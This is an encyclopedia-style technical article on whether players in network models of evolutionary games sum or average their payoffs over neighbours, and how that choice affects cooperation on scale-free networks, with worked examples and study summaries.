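# Payoff normalisation by neighbourhood size and cooperation on networks

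## Games on networks: total earnings, average earnings and copying rules

In models of cooperation on networks, payoff normalisation means dividing a player's earnings by its number of neighbours. These models come from evolutionary game theory, which studies how a behaviour spreads when its success depends on what others do. Each player plays a simple game with all its neighbours and from time to time copies one that did better. The modeller has to decide whether players compare total earnings or average earnings per neighbour. For years few modellers gave this choice much thought. They then found that networks with a few very well-connected players strongly promote cooperation when players compare total earnings, and that dividing by the number of neighbours usually removes most of the gain.

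### The games

Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. If both cooperate, each receives R, the reward; if both defect, each receives P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector receives T, the temptation, and the cooperator receives S, the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) uses T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. With these values, defecting earns 5 rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. Each player therefore earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but two players who both reason this way get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. Modellers usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

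Most of the simulations use the weak prisoner's dilemma, a simplified version with R = 1, T = b > 1 and S = P = 0, so only b varies. This makes the dilemma milder, because a player facing a defector earns nothing whether it cooperates or defects. The game is on the border of the prisoner's dilemma, and its results may not carry over to harsher versions.

Mathematical work tends to use the donation game instead. A cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b, with b greater than c, and a defector pays and gives nothing. So T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Switching from cooperation to defection always saves c, whatever the partner does, which makes the algebra tractable. When payoffs are rescaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, a donation game with b = 3c has T = 1.5 and S = −0.5, whereas the weak version with the same T has S = 0. The letter b is the benefit in the donation game but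 the temptation in the weak version, and the two are easy to confuse when comparing papers.

Studies also use two milder dilemmas. In the snowdrift game, also called hawk-dove or chicken (T > R > S > P), mutual defection is the worst outcome, so the best reply is to do the opposite of one's partner. In the stag hunt (R > T > P > S), the best reply is to do the same as one's partner, and a population can end up with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting.

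### From a mixed crowd to a lattice

Suppose a fraction x of a very large population cooperates, and everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In the donation game, defectors then earn bx on average and cooperators earn bx − c, so defectors earn c more at every value of x. The usual model of growth is the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average. This gives dx/dt = −c·x(1 − x), so the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks exponentially towards zero, and the average payoff, x(b − c), falls with it.

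In "Evolutionary games and spatial chaos" (*Nature*, 1992), Martin Nowak and Robert May placed players on the squares of a grid and had each play the weak prisoner's dilemma only with its neighbours. Nowak's *Evolutionary Dynamics* (2006) describes the version with eight neighbours, the squares a chess king can reach. Each player adds up its payoffs from the eight games. All players then update at the same time, each taking the strategy of whoever scored highest among its neighbours and itself. Only the starting arrangement is random.

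Cooperators survive in blocks because they earn payoffs from one another. A cooperator in the front row of a large block has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5, while one in the row behind earns the full 8. A defector facing the block touches three cooperators and earns 3b. If b is below 5/3, the front-row cooperators earn more than that defector and any defectors around it, so it switches to cooperation. The front-row cooperators have neighbours earning 8 behind them, so they keep cooperating until 3b exceeds 8. A lone cooperator disappears in one step. In a square of defectors, those at the corners earn the most, because each touches five cooperators and earns 5b, which exceeds 8 once b is above 8/5. Clusters of both kinds can therefore grow when b is between 8/5 and 5/3. The pattern does not settle in any practical length of time, but the share of cooperators stays close to 30%.

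These results depend heavily on the copying rule. When players update one at a time, in random order and with a little noise, the straight fronts become ragged and defectors gain. Szabó and Fáth (2007), in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, show cooperators on a square lattice close to extinction at b = 1.036 under a noisy rule. Roca and colleagues compared rules on the eight-neighbour lattice. In the snowdrift game, the lattice helped cooperation up to a temptation of about 1.7 when players copied the best neighbour, but only up to about 1.15 when they copied in proportion to the payoff difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, the lattice had hardly any effect under proportional copying. Nowak and May's clusters survive over a wide range of b in large part because players always identify the most successful neighbour correctly.

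### Networks with and without hubs

A player's degree, written k, is its number of neighbours. A network in which every player has the same degree, such as a lattice, is called regular. A random regular network also gives every player the same degree, but its links are assigned at random. Comparing it with a lattice of the same degree separates the effect of having few partners from the effect of having partners who are also linked to each other.

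In an Erdős-Rényi network, every possible link exists with the same probability p. Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, use 4,900 players and p = 0.000816, which gives an average degree of 4. Degrees vary only modestly, and a player with more than 13 or 14 neighbours would be rare.

A Barabási-Albert network starts from a small group of players and grows as each newcomer links to a few existing players, chosen with probability proportional to their degree. The resulting degrees follow a power law, with the share of players of degree k falling off roughly as k⁻³. Networks with a power law of this sort are called scale-free. With 4,900 players and two links per newcomer, the average degree is again about 4, but the largest degree is usually estimated at about 140. A player with that many neighbours is called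 a hub, and a player with one or few is called a leaf. The star is the extreme case, with one hub linked to every other player and leaves linked only to the hub. Networks with widely differing degrees are called heterogeneous.

### Summing and averaging

Write πᵢⱼ for what player i earns in its game with neighbour j. The accumulated payoff of player i is the sum over its neighbours,

Πᵢ = Σⱼ πᵢⱼ,

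and its averaged payoff, which some authors call normalised or effective, is Πᵢ/kᵢ.

In the donation game, let kᵢ be the number of i's neighbours and nᵢ the number of those that cooperate, and let xᵢ be 1 if i cooperates and 0 if it defects. *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) gives the accumulated payoff as b·nᵢ − c·kᵢ·xᵢ, so a cooperator incurs the cost c once per neighbour. *Evolution of cooperation in an epithelium*, a model of cells in a tissue, uses the averaged payoff b·nᵢ/kᵢ − c·xᵢ. Here a cooperator incurs c only once, and the benefit it receives depends on the share of its neighbours that cooperate.

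Accumulated and average payoffs can rank the same two players differently. In the weak prisoner's dilemma with b = 1.5, suppose a cooperating hub has 50 neighbours, 25 of whom cooperate. One of its neighbours is a defector with two links, to the hub and to another defector. The hub's accumulated payoff is 25 and the defector's is 1.5, but their average payoffs are 0.5 and 0.75. Averaging therefore reverses the direction in which a strategy will spread along the link between them.

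Averaging also changes how a single act of cooperation affects payoffs. When player i helps neighbour j, i's averaged payoff falls by c/kᵢ and j's rises by b/kⱼ. A leaf that cooperates with a hub of degree 50 therefore loses c while the hub gains b/50, whereas a hub that cooperates with a leaf loses c/50 while the leaf gains b. Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, conclude that players in different places play different games when payoffs are averaged, but play the same game at different rates when payoffs are accumulated.

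### One round of a simulation

Nearly all the computer experiments share a skeleton.

1. Build a network and make a random half of the players cooperators.
2. Let every player play one game with each neighbour and add up the results.
3. Divide each total by the player's degree, if payoffs are to be averaged.
4. Pick a player, or all players at once, and apply a copying rule.
5. Go back to step 2.

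All the contentious choices are in steps 3 and 4. Step 3 is one line of code in *Other ways of computing payoffs and other decision rules*, a chapter of an online textbook. Luthi and colleagues ran 15,000 time steps, averaged the share of cooperators over the last 1,000, and repeated this 50 times with a new network each time. Roca and colleagues used 10,000 players and 100 repetitions.

Under proportional imitation, the player i picks one neighbour j at random. If j earned no more than i, nothing happens. If j earned more, i copies j's strategy with probability

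(Πⱼ − Πᵢ) / (D · max(kᵢ, kⱼ)),

where D is the largest payoff in the game minus the smallest, or b in the weak prisoner's dilemma. A probability cannot exceed 1, and that is why the larger degree is there: a total over 50 neighbours can run up to 50 times as high as a single payoff. With averaged payoffs D alone is enough. In the example above, the small defector copies the cooperating hub with probability 23.5/75, about 31%, when payoffs accumulate. When they are averaged it never does, and the hub copies the defector with probability 0.25/1.5, or one in six.

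Using max(kᵢ, kⱼ) in the denominator has an odd side effect. Luthi and colleagues compare two cooperators surrounded entirely by defectors, each of whom has three cooperating neighbours. With S = 0, a cooperator with three such neighbours is certain to defect when its turn comes, while one with six defects with probability one half. The probability approaches zero as the number of defectors grows, although having more of these successful neighbours ought to make cooperation harder to sustain. Luthi and colleagues propose dividing instead by the largest total j could have earned minus the smallest i could have earned, which removes the problem. Most simulations with accumulated payoffs kept max(kᵢ, kⱼ), so their hubs change strategy slowly for a reason unrelated to their success.

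Under imitate-the-best, Nowak and May's rule, each player copies the highest earner in its neighbourhood if that neighbour earned more than the player did. The rule is deterministic and depends only on the ranking of earnings.

The Fermi rule takes its name from a formula in physics. A player compares itself with one random neighbour and copies it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(Πⱼ − Πᵢ))).

β is the strength of selection, sometimes written as 1/K, where K is the noise. A player copies a neighbour with equal earnings half the time, and sometimes copies one that earned less. At β = 1, the small defector in the example copies the hub almost certainly under accumulated payoffs and with probability 44% under averaged payoffs.

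Theorists who want exact results prefer two rules from population genetics. Both turn payoff into fitness, for instance as F = 1 + δ × payoff, where δ sets how strongly payoff affects fitness. Most of the theorems hold for weak selection, meaning δ close to zero. In death-birth updating, a random player vacates its place and its neighbours compete to fill it, with chances proportional to their fitness. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, also interpret this as social learning, in which a player reconsiders its strategy and copies a neighbour's, favouring successful ones. In birth-death updating, a player from the whole population reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour.

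Birth-death and death-birth updating differ only in the order of events, but Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, note that structure may favour cooperation under death-birth updating and never does under birth-death. Under death-birth updating, rivals for an empty place are usually two steps apart, so the help a cooperator gives its neighbours does not go straight to its competitors. Under birth-death updating, a cooperator has to displace the same neighbours it helps. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, prove that on any network where all players have the same total link weight, including regular networks, weak selection with birth-death updating gives exactly the same condition for favouring cooperation as in a well-mixed population.

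The two rules also favour some positions in the network even when payoffs have no effect (δ = 0). In a line of three players, the smallest possible star, death-birth updating replaces one of the two end players two times in three, always with the middle player's strategy. Birth-death updating instead replaces the middle player two times in three. Hubs therefore have an advantage in spreading their strategy under death-birth updating, and leaves have one under birth-death updating. Because this advantage does not depend on payoffs, dividing them by k does not remove it.

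### Why the choice is harmless on a regular network

Suppose every player has the same degree k. The Fermi rule with averaged payoffs then contains β(Πⱼ/k − Πᵢ/k) = (β/k)(Πⱼ − Πᵢ), which is the accumulated version with selection k times weaker. Averaging weakens δ in the same way in the two rules that use fitness. Under weak selection, the size of δ does not affect whether cooperation is favoured, so the threshold in b/c is the same. Under proportional imitation the two versions are identical, because averaging divides payoffs by k and the accumulated version already divides by max(kᵢ, kⱼ), which equals k. Imitate-the-best ranks players the same way with either payoff. Luthi and colleagues confirmed in simulations on lattices that the way payoffs are counted makes no difference.

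With the Fermi rule at β = 1 on an eight-neighbour lattice, accumulated and averaged payoffs may give different cooperation curves. The difference comes from the noise level, not from hubs, because averaging payoffs at β = 1 is equivalent to summing them at β = 1/8, and cooperation on lattices is sensitive to noise.

When degrees differ, the difference in average earnings, Πⱼ/kⱼ − Πᵢ/kᵢ, is not a fixed multiple of the difference in total earnings, Πⱼ − Πᵢ. The two differences can have opposite signs, as they do for the hub and the small defector. No adjustment of β or δ will therefore turn one model into the other.

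### What modellers offer in defence of each

Luthi and colleagues weigh both approaches and argue against plain averaging. One reason to average is that someone with many contacts probably sees each of them less often than someone with two, and keeping up a relationship takes effort. Maciejewski and colleagues add that averaging avoids a bias towards hubs, which can outscore everyone else by collecting a tiny payoff many times. The case for summing is that people differ in how many others they deal with. Those with many contacts have made and kept them through better social skills or more opportunities, and averaging removes the effect of this difference, which is what distinguishes a social network from a grid. Most early work summed payoffs for reasons like these.

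The cost of links is the weaker of the two arguments for dividing a player's earnings by its number of links. If each link costs h, a player with k links loses hk, which is subtracted from total earnings, whereas averaging divides them by k. Luthi and colleagues themselves claim only that averaging captures such costs roughly.

Limited time is a better argument, but every game takes up the time of two players. On a star, the hub takes part in every game, so it plays as many games as all the leaves combined, even if its time is limited. Maciejewski and colleagues worked out how often players meet on networks where the degrees of neighbours are unrelated. If games start on links drawn at random, a player's number of games is proportional to its degree, which matches accumulated payoffs. If instead every player starts the same number of games with neighbours of its choice, a player with ten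 times the average degree plays about five and a half times as many games as an average player. Summing over all neighbours would make that ratio ten, and averaging would make it one.

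## 2005-2006: Summed earnings let hubs spread cooperation

In 2005 Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported in *Physical Review Letters* that cooperators do far better on scale-free networks than on regular ones. Their players played the weak prisoner's dilemma, added up their earnings from all neighbours and copied one another by proportional imitation. The studies that tested and explained this result in the following years also used accumulated payoffs, and most of the gain depends on that choice.

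On scale-free networks with an average degree of 4, cooperation stayed high for all values of b from 1 to 2. This held both on Barabási-Albert networks and on a second kind of scale-free network, whose growth rule produces many triangles of linked players. Santos and Pacheco also tried rings, on which every player has the same number of neighbours to its left and right. According to *Evolutionary games on graphs*, cooperators survived there with anything from 4 to about 64 neighbours each, but the range of b over which they survived shrank as the number of neighbours grew. On scale-free networks, cooperation instead rose with the average degree.

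### Three games on four networks

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts's *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* (2006) covered the full prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt by fixing R at 1 and P at 0 and varying T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1. They used 10,000 players with an average degree of 4, half of them initially cooperators, and updated all players at once by proportional imitation. They let each population settle for 10,000 generations, then averaged the share of cooperators over the next 1,000, in ten runs on each of ten networks.

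The baseline was a complete network, where everyone is connected to everyone else. As expected in a well-mixed population, cooperators died out in the prisoner's dilemma and coexisted with defectors in the snowdrift game. On a random network with only modest differences in degree, some cooperators already survived in part of the prisoner's dilemma range. Cooperation did much better on Barabási-Albert networks, where defectors disappeared from the entire snowdrift range and cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma withstood larger losses from S than on the other networks.

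The last network was a shuffled version of the Barabási-Albert one. Santos and colleagues repeatedly picked two links at random and swapped their ends, which changed who was linked to whom but not how many neighbours each player had. Cooperators did better on this network than on the one with modest differences in degree, but not as well as on the original, so both the spread of degrees and the pattern of links contribute to cooperation.

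These results stayed qualitatively the same when Santos and colleagues updated players one at a time, used other copying probabilities that rise with the payoff difference, or varied the population size from 100 to 100,000. A negative S was still more harmful to cooperation than a high T.

### How a cooperating hub overtakes a defecting one

A hub plays more games, so a cooperating hub can out-earn a defector with fewer neighbours, even though defecting earns more per game. At the start of a simulation, this advantage is not enough to favour cooperation. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs*, Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009) wrote equations for a network where neighbours' degrees are unrelated. If each neighbour cooperates with probability ℓ, a cooperator of degree k′ earns k′ℓ on average and a defector of degree k earns bkℓ, so the defector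 copies the cooperator only if k′ > bk. With b = 1.5, a defector with 20 neighbours copies only cooperators with more than 30, while a cooperator with 20 neighbours copies any defector with more than 13.

This reverses because a hub's neighbours copy it, and its later earnings depend on what they do. In an example with T = 1.5, R = 1 and S = P = 0, one hub cooperates and another defects. The two hubs are linked, each has 20 neighbours, and ten of each hub's neighbours cooperate. The defecting hub earns 10 × 1.5 = 15 and the cooperating hub earns 10. The hubs' other neighbours are small players with two or three links who can earn at most 4.5 each, so they copy the hubs and neither hub copies them.

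Each hub thus becomes surrounded by players using its own strategy. The cooperating hub earns 1 more for every neighbour that switches to cooperation, while the defecting hub loses 1.5 for every neighbour that switches to defection. Suppose the copying goes on until 18 of the cooperating hub's neighbours cooperate and only 2 of the defecting hub's do. The cooperating hub now earns 18 and the defecting hub earns 3. When the defecting hub next compares itself with the cooperating one, it switches to cooperation with probability (18 − 3)/(1.5 × 20), which is one half.

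The copying rule makes it unlikely that the defecting hub will win first, even though it starts with the higher earnings. The cooperating hub compares itself with the defecting hub on one turn in 20 and then switches with probability 5/30, so it switches on one turn in 120. A small defector linked only to the cooperating hub and another defector earns 1.5. It picks the hub on half its turns and copies it with probability 8.5/30, so it switches on about one turn in seven. The neighbours have usually changed sides well before either hub does.

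After the defecting hub switches to cooperation, it may switch back. It has only 2 cooperating neighbours, so it now earns 2, and a small defector next to it may earn as much or more. If it does go back to defecting, it can copy its high-earning cooperating neighbour again. As its small neighbours start to cooperate, it earns more and becomes less likely to switch back.

*Evolutionary games on graphs* simulates almost exactly this situation, with 49 further neighbours per hub and b = 1.5. The neighbours also copied one another at random with probability 0.1, to represent the influence of the rest of the network. Averaged over 1,000 runs, cooperation spread around the cooperating hub and shrank around the defecting one until the cooperating hub earned more. This result requires large hubs and not too much random copying, but the hubs need not be exactly equal in size.

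In a full network the last stage can take a long time, because two hubs seldom compare themselves with each other. Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, followed one run with accumulated payoffs at b = 1.5. The last defecting hub switched to cooperation only after about 16,000 steps, with each player getting one turn per step on average. The defectors around it soon followed, and the share of cooperators rose sharply and stayed high.

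### The cluster around the hubs

Once the hubs cooperate, they keep the other cooperators connected. In *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies*, Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues ran the weak prisoner's dilemma on networks of 4,000 players. After each run settled, they tracked every player for another 10,000 generations and sorted the players into those that always cooperated, always defected or kept switching. On Barabási-Albert networks, the permanent cooperators always formed a single connected cluster that contained the hubs, whereas on Erdős-Rényi networks they formed several separate clusters over a wide range of b.

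A member of such a cluster with m cooperating neighbours earns at least m, while a neighbouring defector earns b for each of its own cooperating neighbours. The member therefore never copies a defector with at most m/b cooperating neighbours, and the cluster is safe if this holds for every member. If a hub has 60 cooperating neighbours and b = 1.5, only a defector with more than 40 cooperating neighbours can threaten it, and hardly any player has that many neighbours. A defector with 3 cooperating neighbours can threaten a small player that also has 3. A single large cluster also exposes fewer of its members to players that switch back and forth. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues found that cooperation declined gradually as b rose on Barabási-Albert networks but abruptly on Erdős-Rényi networks.

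### Different starting shares and less unequal networks

Santos and colleagues always began with half the players cooperating. In *Robustness of cooperation in the evolutionary prisoner's dilemma on complex networks* (2007), Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues varied the starting share of cooperators from 10% to 80%. They again used accumulated payoffs, an average degree of 4 and at least 1,000 repetitions. On Erdős-Rényi networks, cooperation survived at higher b only if the starting share exceeded a threshold. On Barabási-Albert networks, it survived from any starting share as long as b allowed cooperators and defectors to coexist.

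On Barabási-Albert networks, unlike on Erdős-Rényi networks, the final level of cooperation depended on the starting share at every b. The dependence came mostly from players that kept switching and from permanent defectors. The number of permanent cooperators was much less sensitive, and above b = 1.7 it hardly changed with the starting share. In that range, the permanent cooperators were all the players above a certain degree and almost nobody below it. On Erdős-Rényi networks, fewer than 1% of players were permanent cooperators at b between 1.4 and 1.6.

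Random placement gives some hubs to each side, so it matters more than the starting share suggests. *Influence of initial distributions on robust cooperation in evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma* describes simulations that assign the hubs deliberately. When cooperators start on the hubs, even a few of them come to dominate at every b tested. When defectors start there, cooperators can form only small isolated groups, even if the share of defectors is below a critical value.

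Poncela and colleagues also built networks between the Erdős-Rényi and Barabási-Albert types by letting newcomers attach partly at random and partly by preference for well-connected players. With 2,000 players and equal starting shares of cooperators and defectors, cooperation fell smoothly as degrees became more alike. Larger populations helped cooperators even at the same average degree, because the largest hubs were then larger. This fits the mechanism, since hubs gain their advantage under accumulated payoffs by playing more games.

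### Links between hubs

In a Barabási-Albert network, the oldest players have the most neighbours and are also neighbours of one another. Santos and Pacheco found in 2005 that cooperation falls markedly without the links between hubs but stays above its level on regular networks. Results from shuffled networks in 2006 were consistent with this.

In 2009, Poncela and colleagues studied how shuffling affects cooperators. On shuffled networks of 4,000 players, they found fewer permanent cooperators than on either Barabási-Albert or Erdős-Rényi networks, and these cooperators sometimes formed several clusters instead of one. For b between 1.2 and 1.9, most of the cooperation came from players that kept switching between cooperating and defecting. Cooperation still lasted to higher values of b than on Erdős-Rényi networks.

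The two-hub example suggests that links between hubs matter because a defecting hub can copy a cooperating hub only if the two are neighbours. *Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks* (2009) tests this with two stars. If their centres are linked directly, the cooperating hub converts the defecting one, and the leaves follow. If other players stand between the centres, those players keep switching between cooperation and defection. This shields the defecting hub, and its leaves keep defecting.

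Too many links between hubs can reduce cooperation. Nath, Sinha and Roy (2021), in *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation*, rewired Barabási-Albert networks of 1,024 players without changing anyone's degree, and again used accumulated payoffs. They measured how strongly hubs link to hubs by multiplying the degrees at the two ends of each link, adding up the products and dividing by the largest total possible for those degrees. Cooperation was highest when this index was between 0.35 and 0.45 and generally fell on both sides of that range. At low temptation, however, it also held up well at lower values. When the index was high, most hubs were defectors.

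Nath and colleagues conclude that hubs may not be what maintains cooperation. However, the ratio of cooperating to defecting hubs in their data peaked at the same index value as cooperation overall, which suggests a narrower conclusion, that having hubs does not guarantee that they will cooperate. This is probably because a defecting hub's payoff falls only when its neighbours copy it, and neighbours with few links do so quickly while other hubs do so slowly. A defecting hub with many hubs for neighbours can keep exploiting them for a long time.

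### Harsher dilemmas and other copying rules

Santos and colleagues wrote that differences in degree favour cooperation whatever the dilemma. Roca and colleagues later repeated the comparison with accumulated payoffs and an average degree of 8, and found that the size of the gain depended on the game. Under proportional imitation, cooperation in the snowdrift game rose clearly from random regular to Erdős-Rényi to Barabási-Albert networks, but the gain was smaller in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. They attribute the difference to the sign of S, the payoff a cooperator gets against a defector, because a hub's many games reliably raise a cooperator's earnings only if S is positive.

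If a fraction x of a cooperating hub's k neighbours cooperate, the hub earns k(x + S(1 − x)). When S is negative, this is above zero only if x > −S/(1 − S). With S = −0.5, more than a third of the neighbours have to cooperate, and with S = −1 more than half. Below that threshold, adding neighbours in the same proportions lowers the hub's earnings, and its small neighbours have no reason to copy it. The famous 2005 result comes from simulations at S = 0, the edge of the prisoner's dilemma most favourable to hubs, where a cooperating hub can never earn less than zero.

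The copying rule also matters. Under the Fermi rule, the influence of Barabási-Albert networks faded as Roca and colleagues lowered β from 10 to 0.01. Under imitate-the-best, the gain in cooperation remained in the snowdrift game, but cooperation in the stag hunt fell as degrees became more unequal. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was highest on Erdős-Rényi networks, which have no large hubs.

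## 2005-2007: Dividing by the number of neighbours removes most of the gain

In *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?* (2005), Wu, Xu and Wang, three physicists at Lanzhou University, reran an experiment from the same year in which Santos and Pacheco had used each player's total earnings. The main change was that they divided those earnings by the player's degree, so that having more neighbours would not in itself be an advantage. The rest of the set-up was close to the original, with 10,000 players on a Barabási-Albert network with an average degree of 4, the weak prisoner's dilemma with b between 1 and 2, and a random half of the players cooperating at the start. All players updated at the same time for 11,000 steps, and the results were averaged over the last 1,000.

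### Three copying rules with averaged payoffs

Under imitate-the-best, cooperators and defectors coexisted at every b, but the share of cooperators fell quickly as b rose and then stayed low over most of the range. Under proportional imitation, some cooperators also survived at every b, but their share was close to zero above b = 1.4. Under the Fermi rule, which lets a player copy a neighbour who earned less, cooperators died out once b passed a threshold. The threshold was higher when the noise was lower. Physicists had already seen this kind of extinction on square lattices with four neighbours per player.

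Santos and Pacheco had used only proportional imitation, so that rule gives the clearest comparison. When Wu and colleagues reran it with accumulated payoffs, cooperation again dominated from b = 1 to b = 2. They averaged over 20 simulations and Santos and Pacheco over 100, but the gap between the two curves is far too large for that difference to matter.

They concluded that the scale-free structure may not be the crucial factor in cooperation, which goes a little too far. Lattices never produced such high cooperation, whether payoffs were summed or divided, so the gain seems to need both hubs and summed payoffs. They also did not simulate a regular network for comparison, so it was unclear whether any of the gain remained after the division.

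### One link, counted both ways

An example with a single link shows the reason for the drop. Let T = 1.5, R = 1 and S = P = 0. A cooperating hub has 20 neighbours, ten of whom cooperate. One of the other ten is a defector with two neighbours, of whom only the hub cooperates.

| | Hub earns | Defector earns | Who copies whom | Chance of copying when they compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated payoffs | 10 | 1.5 | the defector copies the hub | 8.5/30, about 0.28 |
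| Averaged payoffs | 0.5 | 0.75 | the hub copies the defector | 0.25/1.5, about 0.17 |

The chances come from the two versions of proportional imitation, whose denominators are 1.5 × 20 for accumulated payoffs and 1.5 for averaged ones. *Invasion of cooperation in scale-free networks* (2014) still uses both formulas.

Suppose the hub's ten defecting neighbours are all like this one. With averaged payoffs, the hub picks one of them on half its turns and copies that neighbour one time in six, so it will defect after about twelve turns if nothing else changes. With accumulated payoffs, it would never copy any of them.

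Averaging changes the small defector's behaviour just as much. With accumulated payoffs, it would copy a hub with only two cooperating neighbours, since 2 is more than 1.5. With averaged payoffs, the hub has to earn more than 0.75 per neighbour, which takes 16 cooperating neighbours out of 20. The process that let the cooperating hub win in the two-hub example therefore mostly fails to start. It can still start in some places, because a defector with four neighbours, of whom only the hub cooperates, averages 0.375 and will copy the hub in one out of twelve comparisons with it.

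When players average their payoffs over their neighbours, a cooperator with a fraction x of cooperating neighbours earns x, and a defector with a fraction y earns by. The cooperator earns more only if x > by, regardless of either player's degree. Since x cannot exceed 1, a defector with more than two-thirds of its neighbours cooperating earns more than every cooperator in the network when b = 1.5. A lone defector among cooperators earns b, the highest payoff in the game, and so never changes strategy under proportional imitation. When players sum their payoffs instead, a lone defector with two neighbours earns only 3, and any hub with four cooperating neighbours can convert it, so hubs can eliminate the last defectors with few neighbours.

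### From sums to averages in small steps

Santos and Pacheco pointed out in *A new route to the evolution of cooperation* (2006) that their results are affected if a player's fitness is its accumulated payoff divided by the number of interactions it takes part in during its life. *Other ways of computing payoffs and other decision rules* quotes this sentence, which doesn't give the direction or size of the effect.

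Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci measured the effect in more detail in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks* (2007). They kept the 2005 conditions of 10,000 players, an average degree of 4 and 10,000 time steps, and averaged over 50 runs. They used both proportional imitation and imitate-the-best, and they added the snowdrift game, in which two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Getting through is worth T to each driver, and clearing the snow costs 1, which they split if both shovel. This gives R = T − 1/2, S = T − 1 and P = 0, and the cost-to-benefit ratio of cooperation is r = 1/(2T − 1). In a well-mixed population, a fraction 1 − r of the players cooperates.

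With accumulated payoffs and proportional imitation, Tomassini and colleagues reproduced the high cooperation found in 2005 in both games. With averaged payoffs, cooperation was much lower in both games and about the same as on regular and random networks. They took those reference levels from earlier studies and did not run the regular networks themselves, so this comparison is rough. They argue that averaging makes players earn as if they all had the same number of neighbours. That is true of the earnings, but hubs still have more neighbours who might copy them.

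They also looked at what happens between the two extremes. Instead of dividing the sum by k, they divided it by k to the power d:

Πᵢ = (1/kᵢᵈ) Σⱼ πᵢⱼ, with d between 0 and 1.

Dividing a player's total payoff by its number of neighbours raised to the power d gives the accumulated payoff at d = 0 and the averaged payoff at d = 1. At d = 0.5, a player with four times as many neighbours as another, and the same average payoff per neighbour, has twice the normalised payoff. As d rose from 0 to 1, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell steadily at every temptation value between 1 and 2.

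The start of a simulation helps to explain the decline. With accumulated payoffs, a cooperator of degree k′ then out-earns a defector of degree k only if k′ > bk, as before. Dividing by kᵈ makes earnings grow with degree only as k to the power 1 − d, so the condition becomes

k′/k > b^(1/(1−d)).

With b = 1.5, the cooperator needs 1.5 times as many neighbours as the defector to match its payoff at d = 0, 2.25 times as many at d = 0.5, about 5 times as many at d = 0.75 and about 58 times as many at d = 0.9. At d = 1 no number is enough. The largest hub in a Barabási-Albert network of 10,000 players has roughly 200 neighbours and the smallest players have two, so at d = 0.9 only a handful of cooperating hubs can earn more than the smallest defectors. The calculation covers only the opening rounds, before cooperators have gathered around some hubs and defectors around others, but those rounds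 decide which hubs attract followers. In the example of the hub and the small defector, the hub earns more until d reaches about 0.82.

Cooperation falls gradually as d increases, so a modest discount for having many contacts removes only part of the gain. This matters for the argument over which way of counting is realistic, because hardly anyone believes that a person with 100 contacts has exactly 100 times as much to gain as a person with one, or exactly the same amount. Szolnoki and colleagues soon tried another way of moving between the two extremes. Antonioni and Tomassini, in *Cooperation on Social Networks and Its Robustness* (2012), returned to the question with three copying rules and again found that averaging severely weakens cooperation.

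Tomassini and colleagues had two further complaints about accumulated payoffs. First, adding a constant to every payoff changes the results. Second, new links in the Barabási-Albert model cost nothing, and players are placed on a finished network that happens to suit cooperators, although in most real cases the game and its costs would have shaped the network as it grew. The second objection is a good one, but averaging does not answer it, because players who average their payoffs are placed on the same ready-made network.

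### The same test in a true prisoner's dilemma

All of these prisoner's dilemma results come from the weak version of the game, where S = 0. *Other ways of computing payoffs and other decision rules* repeats the comparison with T = 1.1875, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.1875, which is a donation game with b/c of about 6.3. The chapter again uses 10,000 players on a scale-free network with an average degree of about 4, and it gives one representative run for each setting. With accumulated payoffs, nearly everyone cooperated after a few thousand steps. With averaged payoffs, cooperation soon fell to a very low level. When each player met one random neighbour per step, and so had a single payoff to compare, everyone was defecting after a few steps.

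Modellers who average payoffs usually also drop the larger degree from the denominator of the copying probability. Because that denominator slows copying between hubs and their neighbours, dropping it could have caused some of the fall in cooperation seen in the earlier comparisons. The textbook's model can average payoffs and keep the larger degree in the denominator, and the results are qualitatively the same, so the averaging itself reduces cooperation.

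Averaging removes a gain that, in this harsher game, accumulated payoffs produced only under fairly favourable conditions. When players chose a strategy at random on 1% of their turns, cooperation dropped from nearly 100% to about 50%. When T rose to 1.375 and S fell to −0.375, which lowers b/c to about 3.7, everyone defected within a few hundred steps. Starting with 10% or 20% cooperators instead of half led to little or no cooperation, whereas in Poncela and colleagues' simulations of the weak game cooperators survived from any starting share.

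### Copying the best neighbour, and the order of turns

Tomassini and colleagues found that, with accumulated payoffs, imitate-the-best gave results similar to proportional imitation at low b and low r, but markedly less cooperation at high values. Its outcomes also varied much more from run to run. In all 40 runs of the prisoner's dilemma that they plotted at b = 1.8, cooperation fell at the beginning, and in about a fifth of them it never recovered. Under proportional imitation, cooperation also fell at first but then tended to rise again, sometimes so late that they doubled the runs to 20,000 steps to see it.

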